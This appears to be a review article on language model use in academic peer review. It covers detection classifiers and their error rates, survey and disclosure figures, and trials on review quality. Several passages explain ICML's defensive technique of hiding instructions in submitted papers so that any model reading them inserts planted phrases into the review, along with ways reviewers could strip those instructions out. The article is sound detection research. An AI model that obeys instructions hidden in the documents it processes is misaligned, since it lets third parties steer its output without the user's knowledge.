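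These mistakes also affect some reviewers more than others. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, point out that a test based on style will keep misjudging a person who naturally writes like a model. Five flagged reviews from one person are therefore weaker evidence than five independent flags would be. Saha and colleagues raise a similar doubt about whole papers. In 2026 the NeurIPS position paper track rejected 178 submissions after Pangram flagged a large share of the passages in each and the organisers considered the authors' own declarations. An author's style runs through the whole paper, so errors in different passages may not be independent. If they were, an honestly polished paper would almost never have more than half of its passages flagged.

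Saha and colleagues also tried to improve detection by using information a conference has, such as the paper under review. When they gave the free classifiers the paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion, Fast-DetectGPT caught slightly more of the generated reviews, but its false-positive rate on polished reviews rose from 4.6% to 9.5%. Comparing each review with 45 model-written reviews of the same paper also misjudged at least 4% of the polished ones. A classifier they trained on reviews did best, with a false-positive rate of 1.4% on polished reviews. But when they tested it on Qwen 3's reviews after leaving those out of the training, the rate rose to 11.5%. This is a serious weakness because conferences can't know in advance which models their reviewers will use.

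Some reviewers who ask a model only to polish their writing may also get new criticisms. Models often added these when the prompt included the paper, did not tell the model to preserve the content, or set a word limit longer than the draft. In one case the polished version contained a recommendation to reject, a request for more experiments and a complaint about notation, none of which appear in the printed excerpt of the original. Pangram labelled around 20% of reviews from such prompts as "AI". These flags are harder to call mistakes, because the model had supplied some of the judgments, even if the reviewer only wanted better English.

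### Can polishing explain the ICLR figure?

The best-known use of a classifier on peer reviews is Emi's analysis of ICLR 2026, which rated 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues object that this number probably includes many reviews that people partly wrote. The error rates they measured allow a rough, illustrative test of this objection, assuming those rates also hold for the reviewers and models at ICLR.

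If the 15,899 flagged reviews are 21% of the total, ICLR had roughly 76,000 reviews. If people had written all of them and had a model polish them carefully, Pangram would have flagged about 2,350 at a rate of 3.1%, about a seventh of the actual number. Even at 5.5%, the highest rate for any polishing model, it would have flagged about 4,200. Polishing that leaves the content alone therefore can't explain the 15,899 flagged reviews.

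Polishing with loosely worded prompts comes closer to explaining the number of flagged reviews. Pangram flags around 20% of such reviews, so it would flag about 15,200, but only if every reviewer at the conference had polished this way and none had written a review unaided or had a model write one from scratch.

Reviews expanded from notes could explain many more of the flags. Pangram labelled 92.6% of them "AI", so about 17,200 such reviews, less than a quarter of the total, would produce all 15,899 flags. That is an extreme case, and the real mixture is unknown. The 21% figure is good evidence that models wrote most of the words in many reviews, but much weaker evidence of how many reviewers let a model judge the paper.

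Classifiers are more reliable for comparing groups of reviews than for labelling individual ones. Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on a sample of reviews from ICML 2026, which had randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy on LLM use. The share of reviews labelled "Human" was about 13 percentage points higher under the no-LLM policy than under the limited-use policy. Because the assignment was random, differences in natural writing style can't explain a gap that large. Pangram must have detected real differences in how people used models, even if some of its individual labels were wrong.

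### Instructions hidden in the paper

ICML's test relies on planted phrases rather than a review's style. Rao and colleagues worked out the statistics behind it. For each paper, the organisers draw a phrase at random from a long list and hide an instruction in the paper to include that phrase in the review. They later check whether each review contains the phrase drawn for its paper.

The random draw limits the risk of wrongly flagging an honest reviewer. If a person's review contains k of the N phrases on the list, the chance that the draw picked one of them is k/N, because the draw doesn't depend on what the reviewer wrote. This is true even if the reviewer writes exactly like a chatbot. The sum of these chances over all reviews is an upper limit on the probability of even one wrong flag at the conference. If the sum is too high, the organisers can set aside the reviews and phrases that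 contribute most to it, as long as they do so before looking at which phrase belongs to which paper.

Rao and colleagues checked this on real ICLR reviews from 2021 and 2024, for which nobody had planted any phrases. One list had 109,989 invented citations, each a surname and a year. The 10,022 reviews from 2021 together contained about 320 matches with this list. Dividing 320 by 109,989 gives a chance of at most 0.3% that any of those reviews would contain the citation drawn for it.

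A list of 1,000 rare technical terms worked much less well, because the average review contained between four and five of them. Testing reviews individually with this list wrongly flagged up to 0.5% of them. When the researchers instead limited the error rate for the whole conference, none of their lists produced a false flag. The technical terms then caught almost none of the model-written reviews the researchers had mixed in, but the invented citations still caught at least 92%.

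ICML drew two phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000. That makes about 14 billion possible pairs, so the chance of drawing any particular pair is under one in ten billion. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.0001 that the test would wrongly flag even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the no-LLM policy. This is higher than 53,000 divided by 14 billion, presumably because ordinary reviews contain several of the listed phrases by chance and so match more than one pair. The calculation covers only chance matches, so the manual check of every flagged review was still needed to rule out other innocent explanations.

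The test produces far more false negatives than false positives. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most of the leading models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, but not always. The test also works only if the reviewer gives the file to a model and the planted phrases end up in the review. Agarwal and colleagues accept that it may catch only "some of the most egregious and careless uses". It flagged about 1.5% of the reviews under the no-LLM policy, although more than a fifth of the reviewers surveyed under that policy admitted to using a model.

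### Which rules a venue can enforce

Under a complete ban, a flag from the hidden-instruction test is strong enough evidence to justify a penalty, because it shows that a model processed the paper and that some of the model's output reached the review. It doesn't show how much the model contributed, but a complete ban prohibits any use.

Classifiers are less useful for enforcing a ban than their results on fully generated reviews suggest. A venue that forbids all use would have to act on the label "Mixed" as well as "AI". Even then, Pangram would miss most polished reviews, since it labelled 74.7% of them "Human". GPTZero missed only 10.5% of polished reviews, but it labelled 1% of unaided human reviews "AI". At that rate, it would have produced about 530 wrong accusations if all 53,000 reviews under ICML's ban had been unaided. Both classifiers did fairly well on fully generated reviews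 that had been run through software to disguise them. Pangram labelled 92.8% of these "AI" or "Mixed", and GPTZero labelled 86.7% "AI". Saha and colleagues didn't test reviewers who try harder to hide their use, and they expect a ban to catch mainly careless ones.

A polishing-only rule is harder to enforce. The hidden-instruction test doesn't help when reviewers are allowed to give the paper to a model, as ICML found under its limited-use policy. Classifiers would wrongly flag too many reviewers who had followed the rule, so Saha and colleagues conclude that venues can't currently enforce such rules. A lower error rate would not fully solve this, because the rule depends on whether a criticism came from the reviewer or the model, and the wording of the finished review may not reveal that. Kim and colleagues also doubt that conferences can enforce rules about particular uses of a model by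 examining reviews afterwards, and they suggest putting more effort into guidance and incentives.

A venue can use a classifier's flags only to decide which reviews to read more closely, as ICLR did in 2026, and punish only faults that anyone can check. With a false-positive rate of 3%, area chairs then spend some time on wrongly flagged reviews, but innocent reviewers don't lose their papers. Saha and colleagues do see a drawback to publishing error rates like theirs, because a reviewer who did break the rules can blame the classifier.

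## How common the use is, and how little of it is disclosed

Three measures cover reviewers' compliance with ICML 2026's no-LLM policy. The hidden-instruction test flagged 795 of about 53,000 reviews, or 1.5%. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers (165 of 732) admitted to using a model. Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on a sample of reviews of no-LLM papers, and it labelled only 52.2% of them "Human". A reader who saw only one of these figures could conclude that reviewers rarely broke the ban, that about a fifth of them did, or that nearly half did.

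### Three counts of one broken ban

Part of the gap arises because the test gives a percentage of reviews, while the survey gives a percentage of people. ICML placed 63% of its reviewers, or roughly 11,000 people, under the ban, so the 506 it caught were between 4% and 5% of that group. That is closer than 1.5% to the survey's 22.5%, but still far below it.

The test also misses most kinds of use, such as asking a chatbot about a theorem and then writing the review alone. Agarwal and colleagues add that the method was public for almost the whole review period, so anyone who had heard of it could remove the instruction or delete the planted phrases.

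Most of the reviewers caught probably used a model for only some of their papers, or edited its text enough to remove the phrases used to detect it. On average, 1.6 of their about five reviews were flagged, and only 51 of them had more than half flagged. Most leading models usually followed the hidden instruction, so a reviewer who pasted in a model's answer for all five papers would nearly always have had more than half flagged.

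The 497 rejected papers are a poor measure of language model use, because their number depends on how many of the people caught were reciprocal reviewers. ICML first announced that all 506 were, then corrected the number to 398 on 26 March.

The survey covers a much wider range of conduct than the test, because even asking a model what a term meant broke the ban. Among all surveyed reviewers who had used a model, under either policy, 73.8% used it to polish their own text, 66.5% to understand the paper and 37.5% to look into related work. Many of the 165 may therefore have come up with every criticism in their reviews themselves.

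Only about one in fifteen of the reviewers under the ban answered the survey, and the organisers had excluded everyone they caught breaking it. Kim and colleagues put the excluded group at 1–2% of all reviewers, although 506 people would be nearly 3%. They also corrected for the large number of Gold award winners among the respondents, which only moved the estimate from 22.5% to 23.3%. Such a correction can't account for reviewers who broke the ban and didn't respond. They had good reason to ignore the survey, even though it was anonymous, because others had lost their papers for breaking the same rule. In addition, 124 respondents said they were unsure which policy they had been under, and Kim and colleagues suspect that some of them were reluctant to say.

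The exclusion makes a modest difference. If the respondents were typical of the reviewers who weren't caught, adding the 506 back would raise the share who used a model to about 26%. On that assumption, the hidden-instruction test would have caught fewer than one in five of the people who broke the ban.

Pangram's figure is the hardest to interpret. It comes from a sample of 800 reviews, weighted to represent the whole conference, and the 95% confidence interval for reviews of no-LLM papers runs from 45.9% to 58.4%. The other reviews in this group were labelled "AI" or "Mixed", and "Mixed" can mean fairly light editing. Some of that editing may have been allowed, because the ban exempted inadvertent LLM use through ordinary grammar checkers. In Saha and colleagues' test, Pangram labelled 11% of the human reviews "Mixed" when they had been edited only with Grammarly.

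Mistakes of that kind are too rare to explain the gap between Pangram's figure and the survey's. Even if 26% of reviewers used a model and Pangram detected it in all their reviews, it would have to mislabel nearly 30% of everyone else's reviews to reach 52.2%. The required error rate is actually higher, because Pangram labels about three quarters of polished reviews "Human". The most likely explanation is that the survey figure is too low, perhaps by a lot, although Pangram's error rates on real ICML reviews are unknown.

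### Crossing the line under the limited-use policy

Under the limited-use policy, 91.5% of the surveyed reviewers had used a model, and 36.5% (155 of 425) had used it for something the policy explicitly forbade. The most common forbidden use was brainstorming feedback, questions or edge cases, which 24.2% reported. Some reviewers had a model draft an outline or parts of the review (16.2%) or identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses (14.8%).

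Limited-use reviewers were more likely to admit breaking their rules than those under the ban, even though their rules were looser. Their violations were also more serious, since they had to hand over some of the judging to break the rules, while a no-LLM reviewer could do so by asking a model for one definition. The 36.5% excludes uses the policy didn't mention, such as having a model check technical correctness. If ICML had counted that as judging the paper, the figure would have been higher.

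Area chairs used models about as often as reviewers did. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 75 (46.9%) had used one for their duties. Among the 72 who described what they did, 47.2% had used a model to polish their writing and 45.8% to combine the views of several reviewers, which is much of a meta-review's purpose. Another 5.6% had a model draft part of the meta-review. A paper whose reviews were all written without a model could therefore still receive a decision based on a model's summary of those reviews.

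### Other conferences and journals

Few other venues have evidence nearly as varied as ICML's, and for most the only figures come from running a classifier on published reviews. The early estimates are now mainly of historical interest. For roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release, Liang and colleagues estimated a higher share of model text at EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference (16.9%), than at ICLR (10.6%), and found no significant sign of it in the Nature group's journals.

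Language model use soon reached journal reviews too. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a classifier on reviews from 2021 and imitations written by a DeepSeek model. It flagged 8 of 460 sampled reviews at Nature Communications in 2024 and 50 of 406 in 2025, with the steepest rise in the last quarter of 2024. Because the imitations all came from one model, the classifier may miss reviews written with others.

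In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale found AI-generated text in 4.8% of 2024 reviewer comments at ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). The share had begun to rise in early 2023. Their tool wrongly flagged only 4 of 12,908 older comments, but it could not tell whether a model had written, translated or edited the text.

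The most recent figures come from *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026). Gusev ran two classifiers, MELD and GigaCheck, on reviews from three conferences and five groups of journals, including the ICLR 2027 reviews, which became public in November 2026. Gusev set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged only one in a thousand reviews from before 2023. Where a row in the table names both classifiers, MELD's figure comes first.

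| Venue and year | Method | Denominator | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | Classifier trained on 2021 reviews | 1,961 sampled reviews | 20.0% AI-generated | Shen and Wang |
| ICLR 2026 | Pangram | About 76,000 reviews | 21% fully generated, over half with some AI text | Emi |
| ICLR 2026 | MELD, GigaCheck | 75,674 reviews | 44.6%, 16.5% | Gusev |
| ICLR 2027 | MELD, GigaCheck | 125,850 reviews | 62.7%, 16.8% | Gusev |
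| ICML 2025 | MELD, GigaCheck | 12,449 reviews of accepted papers | 35.5%, 16.6% | Gusev |
| NeurIPS 2025 | MELD, GigaCheck | 22,324 reviews of accepted papers | 18.6%, 9.4% | Gusev |
| PLOS journals, 2024–26 | MELD, GigaCheck | 12,400 sampled reviews | 31.4%, 22.9% | Gusev |
| F1000 platforms, 2024–26 | MELD, GigaCheck | 8,049 sampled reviews | 29.3%, 22.5% | Gusev |
| Nature Communications, 2025 | Classifier trained on 2021 reviews | 406 sampled reviews | 12.3% AI-generated | Shen and Wang |
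| AACR journals, 2024 | Pangram | 7,211 reviewer comments | 4.8% with AI text | Evanko and Di Natale |
| Survey by the publisher Frontiers | Self-report | 1,645 researchers | More than half had used AI while reviewing | Shen and Wang, citing Nature |

At *Organization Science*, a management journal, over 30% of reviews showed some AI involvement, which is close to MELD's figures for PLOS and F1000. NeurIPS hid instructions in its 2026 papers much as ICML did, but no count of the reviews it flagged seems to be public. Its organisers told The Transmitter that discussing the instructions in detail would make them less effective.

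The ICLR series is the longest, and the classifiers gave similar rates for it through 2025. Shen and Wang's classifier flagged 7.3% of the 2024 reviews, MELD 6.1% and GigaCheck 5.8%. In 2025 the figures were 20.0%, 17.8% and 15.9%. MELD's rate then rose to 44.6% in 2026 and 62.7% in 2027, while GigaCheck's hardly changed.

Polishing might account for some of this. When Gusev had a model polish human reviews, MELD flagged 39.5% of them and GigaCheck only 7.7%. If the growth since 2025 came mostly from people polishing their own reviews, MELD would detect much more of it than GigaCheck.

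But polishing can't explain the whole difference. Even if models polished every ICLR 2027 review they didn't write, MELD's 62.7% would mean that they wrote about 38% of the reviews. GigaCheck caught about two thirds of fully generated reviews in its weakest test, so it should then have flagged around 30% of the ICLR reviews, nearly twice as many as it did. At least one of the classifiers must be behaving differently on real reviews than on the test texts. For example, reviewers may edit more heavily than Gusev's polishing prompt did. MELD's threshold may also be too low. Its makers trained it on peer reviews from sources they don't name, and if those include the old reviews that Gusev used to set the threshold, MELD will flag too many new ones.

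A similar disagreement affects the best-known figure for ICLR 2026. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts reviews into those generated by a model, those refined by a model and those written by a human. On reviews of about 600 randomly chosen papers, it classified 5% as generated, 61% as refined and 34% as human. EditLens, the Pangram model behind Emi's count, classified 24% of the same reviews as generated, 32% as refined and 44% as human. Nobody knows how these reviews were actually written, so the comparison can't show which classifier is better.

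Both classifiers find that most ICLR 2026 reviews contain some text written by a model. The share of reviews written entirely by a model is much less certain, and the 21% figure is best read as one classifier's estimate.

Surveys such as the one by Frontiers avoid the problems of classifiers, but they count reviewers who have ever used AI, not reviews written with it. The "more than half" includes a researcher who once asked a chatbot to fix a paragraph, even if they wrote their next twenty reviews without help. Other surveys have found less use. Many of the medical reviewers surveyed in *Attitudes and perceptions toward the use of artificial intelligence chatbots* had not used chatbots for reviewing, though they were interested in training.

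### What reviewers disclose

Hardly any reviewers disclose that they used a model, even when the form asks. The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, reminds reviewers of its AI rules when it invites them, and asks on submission whether they used AI. Only 0.7% reported any use between July 2023 and March 2025, according to Science Editor (2025). *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, a study of 13 of the network's journals by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, reports that the rate was highest at JAMA Network Open, at 0.9%. The rate was higher among reviewers from the UK, at 2.7%.

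JAMA's 0.9% and ICLR's 21% cover different reviewers and different kinds of use, so the gap between them doesn't measure undisclosed use. JAMA's reviewers are mostly medical researchers, and the AACR figures suggest that reviewers in medicine used models much less than those in machine learning, at least in 2024. JAMA's figure also counts declarations of any help, including grammar correction, which classifiers often miss, while the 21% counts only reviews that Pangram rated as fully generated.

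JAMA and ICLR also have different rules. JAMA's confidentiality policy forbids reviewers to enter any part of the manuscript or the review into a chatbot, so a reviewer who discloses using one may be admitting to a violation. Perlis and colleagues think this may be one reason so few reviewers disclosed use, and they consider underreporting likely. ICLR's 2026 reviewers could use models as long as they disclosed it, so they risked less by doing so, and we can't infer from JAMA's disclosure rate how many of those who used models disclosed it.

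A fair comparison needs disclosure and detection data for the same documents. The AACR has both for authors, who may use AI to prepare manuscripts but must disclose it. Its classifier found AI-generated text in 23% of abstracts submitted in 2024. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a Nature report that fewer than 25% of authors who used AI had disclosed it.

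The AACR's figures for the first half of 2025 are similar. The classifier flagged the abstracts of 36% of 7,177 manuscripts, while authors disclosed some use in 9% of all submissions. Even if all those disclosures were for flagged manuscripts, three quarters of the flagged manuscripts had none.

There was no ban on using AI, so fear of breaking one can't explain why the authors didn't disclose their use. They may have thought a little editing wasn't worth mentioning, or worried that editors would think less of the paper. Evanko and Di Natale found that manuscripts with AI-generated text were considerably more likely to be rejected before review. Those manuscripts may have been weaker in other ways, so this doesn't show that editors penalised AI use, but an author who knew of the pattern would have had a reason not to disclose AI use.

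For reviewers, the closest thing to a comparison within one venue comes from ICML, where they affirmed on the review form that they had followed their assigned policy. In the later anonymous survey, 165 reviewers under the ban and 155 under the limited-use policy reported doing something their policy forbade. These 320 were 28% of the 1,157 respondents who knew which policy they had been under, a fairly conscientious group. Their answers contradict the assurance they had given the conference, though some may have misunderstood the limits when they filled in the form.

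Undisclosed AI use is also common outside peer review. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 48,340 people in which about half of the employees had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy. More than half had concealed their use and presented AI output as their own work.

ICLR may soon be able to produce better figures by comparing how many reviewers submit their prompts and original assessments under the 2027 rules with the share of reviews that classifiers flag. The organisers would still have to account for unaided reviews that are wrongly flagged and for language model polishing that the classifiers miss.

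### The reasons reviewers give

In the ICML survey, 527 reviewers who had used a model said whether any of their use might have been inappropriate. Those who thought so often blamed their workload, mentioning "the sense of being overwhelmed by review load", which led them to rely on a model more than they had intended. Saving time was the benefit that reviewers reported most often. Of those who used a model, 76.3% said it had shortened the work, while 12.5% said they had spent longer.

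The load is certainly growing. Gusev's collection contains 19,461 ICLR 2026 papers with at least three reviews, and 40,559 for 2027.

Others said they hadn't known which uses were allowed. One found it "unclear if certain activity is allowed or should be allowed". This excuse is believable under the limited-use policy, which didn't mention several common uses. It is much less convincing under the ban, since ICML showed reviewers their policy in the reviewing system and repeated it on every paper they had to review. A few borderline cases remained, such as a search engine that puts an AI-written answer above its results, but the policy exempted such inadvertent use. Uncertainty about the limits therefore probably explains a good part of the 36.5% but little of the 22.5%.

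Some reviewers seem to have broken the rules gradually. One respondent called their own use slightly inappropriate because they didn't feel that they completely owned the review. A reviewer like this may have started with a permitted question about the paper and only later noticed how much of the assessment had come from the model's answers. Heavy workloads may make this more likely, since hurried reviewers don't have time to check a model's suggestions against the paper.

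### How much difference the rules make

Of the 609 reviewers who explained why they avoided models, 61.7% mentioned complying with the policy. This was the most common reason, though many gave others as well. In all, 22.2% wanted to protect their own judgment or responsibility, 21.5% didn't trust models to do the work well, and 12.2% had no need of one.

People may overstate how much a rule influenced them, so ICML's randomised experiment is more informative. The conference randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to limited use. All of them had been willing to work under either policy, and their papers all allowed limited use. Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on 500 reviews from each group, all of papers that both groups had reviewed. Pangram labelled 48.2% of the reviews "Human" under the ban and 35.4% under limited use.

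The ban therefore reduced the share of reviews with signs of model text from about 65% to about 52%, a drop of one fifth, but most of the use that Pangram could detect continued. ICML introduced its ban with frequent reminders and a detection method that people knew about, so a ban stated only in a conference handbook might have less effect.

Reviewers who asked for the ban seem to have followed it better than those who were assigned it after saying they would accept either policy. Pangram labelled 59.0% of the first group's reviews "Human", compared with 47.4% of the second group's. Among reviewers who asked for limited use and got it, the share was 29.0%. These figures fit the argument by ICML's program chairs that people are more likely to follow a policy they chose, but they don't prove it, because people who ask for a ban probably wouldn't have used a model much anyway.

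Comparing venues is a poor way to judge their rules. In 2025, ICML banned all use of models in reviewing, while NeurIPS allowed some. Yet MELD flagged 35.5% of reviews at ICML and 18.6% at NeurIPS, and GigaCheck also flagged far more at ICML. The ban is unlikely to have encouraged people to use models. The two conferences ran at different times of the year with different forms and reviewers, and any of these differences could matter more than the policy.

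In the last quarter of 2023, the AACR's journals banned reviewers from using generative AI. Evanko and Di Natale report that detections in reviewer comments then fell by "more than 50%", but the counts they give are 46 and 34, a fall of about 26%. Their abstract doesn't explain the mismatch. With counts this small, a drop of 12 could be due to chance. Detections soon began to rise again at a steady rate while the ban remained in force.

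## What language model help does to the quality of a review

ICML's ban slightly reduced reviewers' use of language models. Whether their reviews got better or worse depends partly on what counts as a good review.

A review's criticisms should be correct, and specific enough for the author to act on. An author who reads that the paper never compares its method with the strongest existing one can run that comparison, which a remark that the experiments are weak wouldn't tell them to do. A correct and specific review can still miss the error that undermines the main result. It may also be of little use to the authors if the one important criticism is hard to find among ten accurate remarks about notation.

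Few studies measure any of this directly. Most ask area chairs, authors or other researchers to rate reviews, and a review's appearance can mislead them. Kim and colleagues cite a NeurIPS 2022 experiment in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that the experimenters had lengthened without adding useful information. Models can easily produce extra text, so a high rating for a model-assisted review may partly reflect its length.

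### Two randomised comparisons at ICML

ICML 2026 tested its two policies, a ban and limited use, by randomly assigning papers and, separately, reviewers. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors had accepted either policy, the conference switched a random 10% (1,686) to the ban. Only reviewers working under the ban could review the switched papers. Reviewers from both groups could review the remaining 15,191. Judging by the conference's totals, about six in ten reviews of those remaining papers came from people under the limited-use policy.

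The second comparison involves the 1,920 reviewers whom ICML randomly assigned to one policy or the other. ICML assigned the policies after matching reviewers with papers, so the policy could not influence who reviewed what. Kim and colleagues compared the two groups' reviews of each of the 940 papers that had at least one review from each group, so differences in paper quality can't explain the results.

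The last column of the table shows the average difference on those 940 papers, with its 95% confidence interval. A positive number means the value was higher under limited use.

| Outcome | Papers switched to the ban | Papers not switched | Same paper, limited use minus ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | not compared |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 (−0.067 to 0.071) |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 (−0.064 to 0.072) |
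| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 (44 to 354) |
| Area chairs' rating | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 (−0.112 to 0.097) |

Scores, confidence and acceptance hardly moved. Reviews were 5.5–7% longer under the limited-use policy, depending on the comparison.

The area chairs' ratings are harder to interpret. Chairs rated each review from 0 to 6, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to account for strict and lenient chairs, so 1 means one standard deviation above that chair's average. Reviews of the papers that stayed under the limited-use policy scored 0.08 higher than reviews of the switched papers. The comparison within papers showed no such advantage, but only 560 of the 940 papers had the necessary ratings. The confidence interval for this comparison includes 0.08, so the two results don't contradict each other.

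Length may account for about half of that small advantage. Kim and colleagues found that an extra 1,000 characters was associated with a rating about 0.20 higher, and when they controlled for length, the advantage shrank from 0.08 to 0.04.

### What the trial could have missed

The trial could have missed a large effect of language models on reviews, because it compared two policies and many reviewers under the ban used models anyway. According to Pangram's labels, the ban raised the share of human-written reviews by only 12.8 percentage points. If a policy changes how only about one review in eight is written, even a large effect on those reviews will barely show in the average.

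A rough calculation illustrates how large the hidden effect could be. Suppose that the policy changed scores only by changing whether a model contributed to a review, and that it did so for exactly 12.8% of reviews. Dividing the average difference by 0.128 then gives the effect of model use on the score of a single review:

- best estimate: 0.002 / 0.128 ≈ 0.02
- lower end: −0.067 / 0.128 ≈ −0.52
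- upper end: 0.071 / 0.128 ≈ 0.55

Using a model might therefore lower a reviewer's score by about half a point on the six-point scale, raise it by about as much, or have no effect. If every reviewer of an average submission scored it half a point higher, it would move up to roughly the top quarter of submissions, close to the line for acceptance.

The calculation depends on assumptions that may be wrong. It assumes that nobody used a model less because they were allowed to use one, and that the policy didn't affect scores in some other way, such as by making reviewers under the ban more careful. It also assumes that Pangram's labels are correct, although Pangram misses most light polishing. And it treats 12.8 points as exact, although sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 7 and 19. At 7, the range would be nearly twice as wide.

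Comparing papers gives a tighter estimate. Pangram labelled 58.8% of reviews of the switched papers "Human", against 37.0% for the others, a gap of about 22 percentage points. The same division, using the published averages and their spread, gives an effect on the score of between roughly −0.1 and +0.2 points. But the switched papers also had different kinds of reviewers. People who had asked for the ban could review them, while people assigned to limited use could not. If those who ask for a ban are stricter or more lenient than other reviewers, this could hide or mimic an effect of the models. Still, the result makes a half-point shift in the average score less likely.

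The trial provides even less evidence about quality. Dividing the within-paper difference in area chairs' ratings by 0.128 gives a range from almost 0.9 standard deviations worse to nearly 0.8 better, which rules out very little. Nobody checked whether the reviews' criticisms were correct. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reviews written with a model may look better to area chairs without being more accurate or useful.

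Any such estimate also averages over very different uses. The reviewers whose behaviour changed were mostly people willing to follow a rule, and many of them probably used models to polish their writing or understand the paper. We can't learn from the trial what happens when a reviewer pastes in a complete review from a chatbot.

### What reviewers think they gain

In the survey after the conference, 76.2% of reviewers who used models said that doing so had improved their reviews, and 3.4% said it had made them worse. Two thirds said it reduced their effort, and 57.2% said they felt more confident in their evaluations. Area chairs who used models gave similar answers, and 68.5% said their meta-reviews were better.

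Of the reviewers who used a model, 83.7% said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully, and 82.6% said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews. About half of this second group made an exception for minor details, which is odd if they had checked their reviews very carefully.

Reviewers in the trial rated their confidence almost identically under the two policies, although a real increase among a minority of them could have been too small to detect. Greater confidence would be weak evidence of better reviews. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in computer science reviewing that found no correlation between reviewers' confidence and the quality of their reviews, judged by criteria such as the absence of false claims. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

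The reported savings in time and effort are more believable, since reviewers know roughly how long a review takes them. These savings help someone with five papers to judge, even if quality stays the same. But reviewers may save some of that time by spending less of it reading the paper.

### Reviews that happen to contain model text

Other researchers have compared reviews that a detector flags with those it doesn't. These studies can cover many thousands of reviews, but the researchers didn't randomly assign who would use a model.

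Latona and colleagues found that reviews written with a model's help at ICLR 2024 tended to give higher scores, and that the papers that received them were more likely to be accepted. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports this finding, studied what reviewers write about at ICLR and NeurIPS. Reviews at both conferences have become longer and more fluent since ChatGPT's release. Reviews with signs of model help spend more of their text summarising the paper and less on its originality than other reviews do.

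Authors learn little from a summary of their own paper, but language models may not have caused the shift towards summary and standard phrasing. Wu and colleagues found this shift especially among reviewers who reported low confidence. A reviewer who doesn't know the area well has less to say about originality and more reason to ask a model for help, and may give a generous score to be safe. Without a model, such a reviewer might have written much the same review with worse grammar.

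The evidence from *Organization Science* is better because its editors could compare reviews of the same manuscript and follow the same reviewer across manuscripts. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, used Pangram to score each review from 0 (no sign of AI) to 1 (all AI). A score of 1 rather than 0 was associated with a drop of about 2.4 standard deviations in reading ease, a standard measure based on the length of words and sentences. Reviews with more AI text also used more words about theory and fewer about data, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

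Because the comparison holds the reviewer constant, it rules out that worse writers simply use more AI. But the same person may turn to a model when they are busy, bored, or reviewing a manuscript outside their expertise, and would have written a thinner review anyway. The measures are also crude, since a review with long words can still be right, and counting words like "sample" or "regression" doesn't show whether a comment about the data is any good.

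Gartenberg and colleagues found little evidence that AI-written reviews affected whether the journal rejected a paper. They suspect that editors ignore these reviews and rely on their own judgment or on the other reviewers. If so, the reviews harm the editors, who have to do more of the work themselves.

### Feedback on a reviewer's draft

ICLR ran a much cleaner test during reviewing for its 2025 conference by randomly choosing which reviewers would be offered a model's help. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* Their system read each selected review about an hour after the reviewer submitted it and sent back comments that only the reviewer and the program chairs could see. It looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and rude remarks. The researchers designed it not to suggest new criticisms.

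Five calls to a model produced each set of comments. Two drafted suggestions separately, a third merged them, a fourth removed anything inaccurate or petty, and the last put the result into a standard format. Automated tests then blocked comments that merely restated the review or gave the reviewer nothing to act on.

In one case, a reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table in the paper that already had results for Llama 2, so the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 on a particular dataset, a question the authors could answer.

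Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues had chosen these examples from reviewers who took up more than 60% of the suggestions, so the 89% applies to reviewers who make good use of the feedback. Some of the preference may also be for length, since revised reviews were on average 80 words longer.

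The effects were small across all reviewers selected for feedback, most of whom changed nothing. Their reviews grew by 14 words more than those in the control group. Authors' replies were 6% longer and reviewers' answers to them were 5.5% longer, which may mean they had more to discuss. Of the papers with at least one selected review, 32.3% were accepted, compared with 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

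This is the best causal evidence that a model can improve reviews, but it covers only a narrow kind of help, given after the reviewer had read the paper and reached a judgment. ICML recommended the same order under its limited-use policy.

### Reviews that AI writes alone

Authors and reviewers at AAAI's 2026 conference could compare human reviews with one written entirely by an AI system. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. It examined each paper in five stages, covering the argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for related work. It then criticised and revised its own draft.

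In 5,834 survey responses, people rated human and AI reviews from −2 to 2 on nine criteria. The AI reviews did better on six, including identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). They did worse on overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

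All respondents knew which reviews came from the AI. Authors also supplied about 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Authors are not neutral judges of a human review that recommends rejecting their paper, and the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations to resent. The AI's advantage was in fact larger among authors than among reviewers and chairs.

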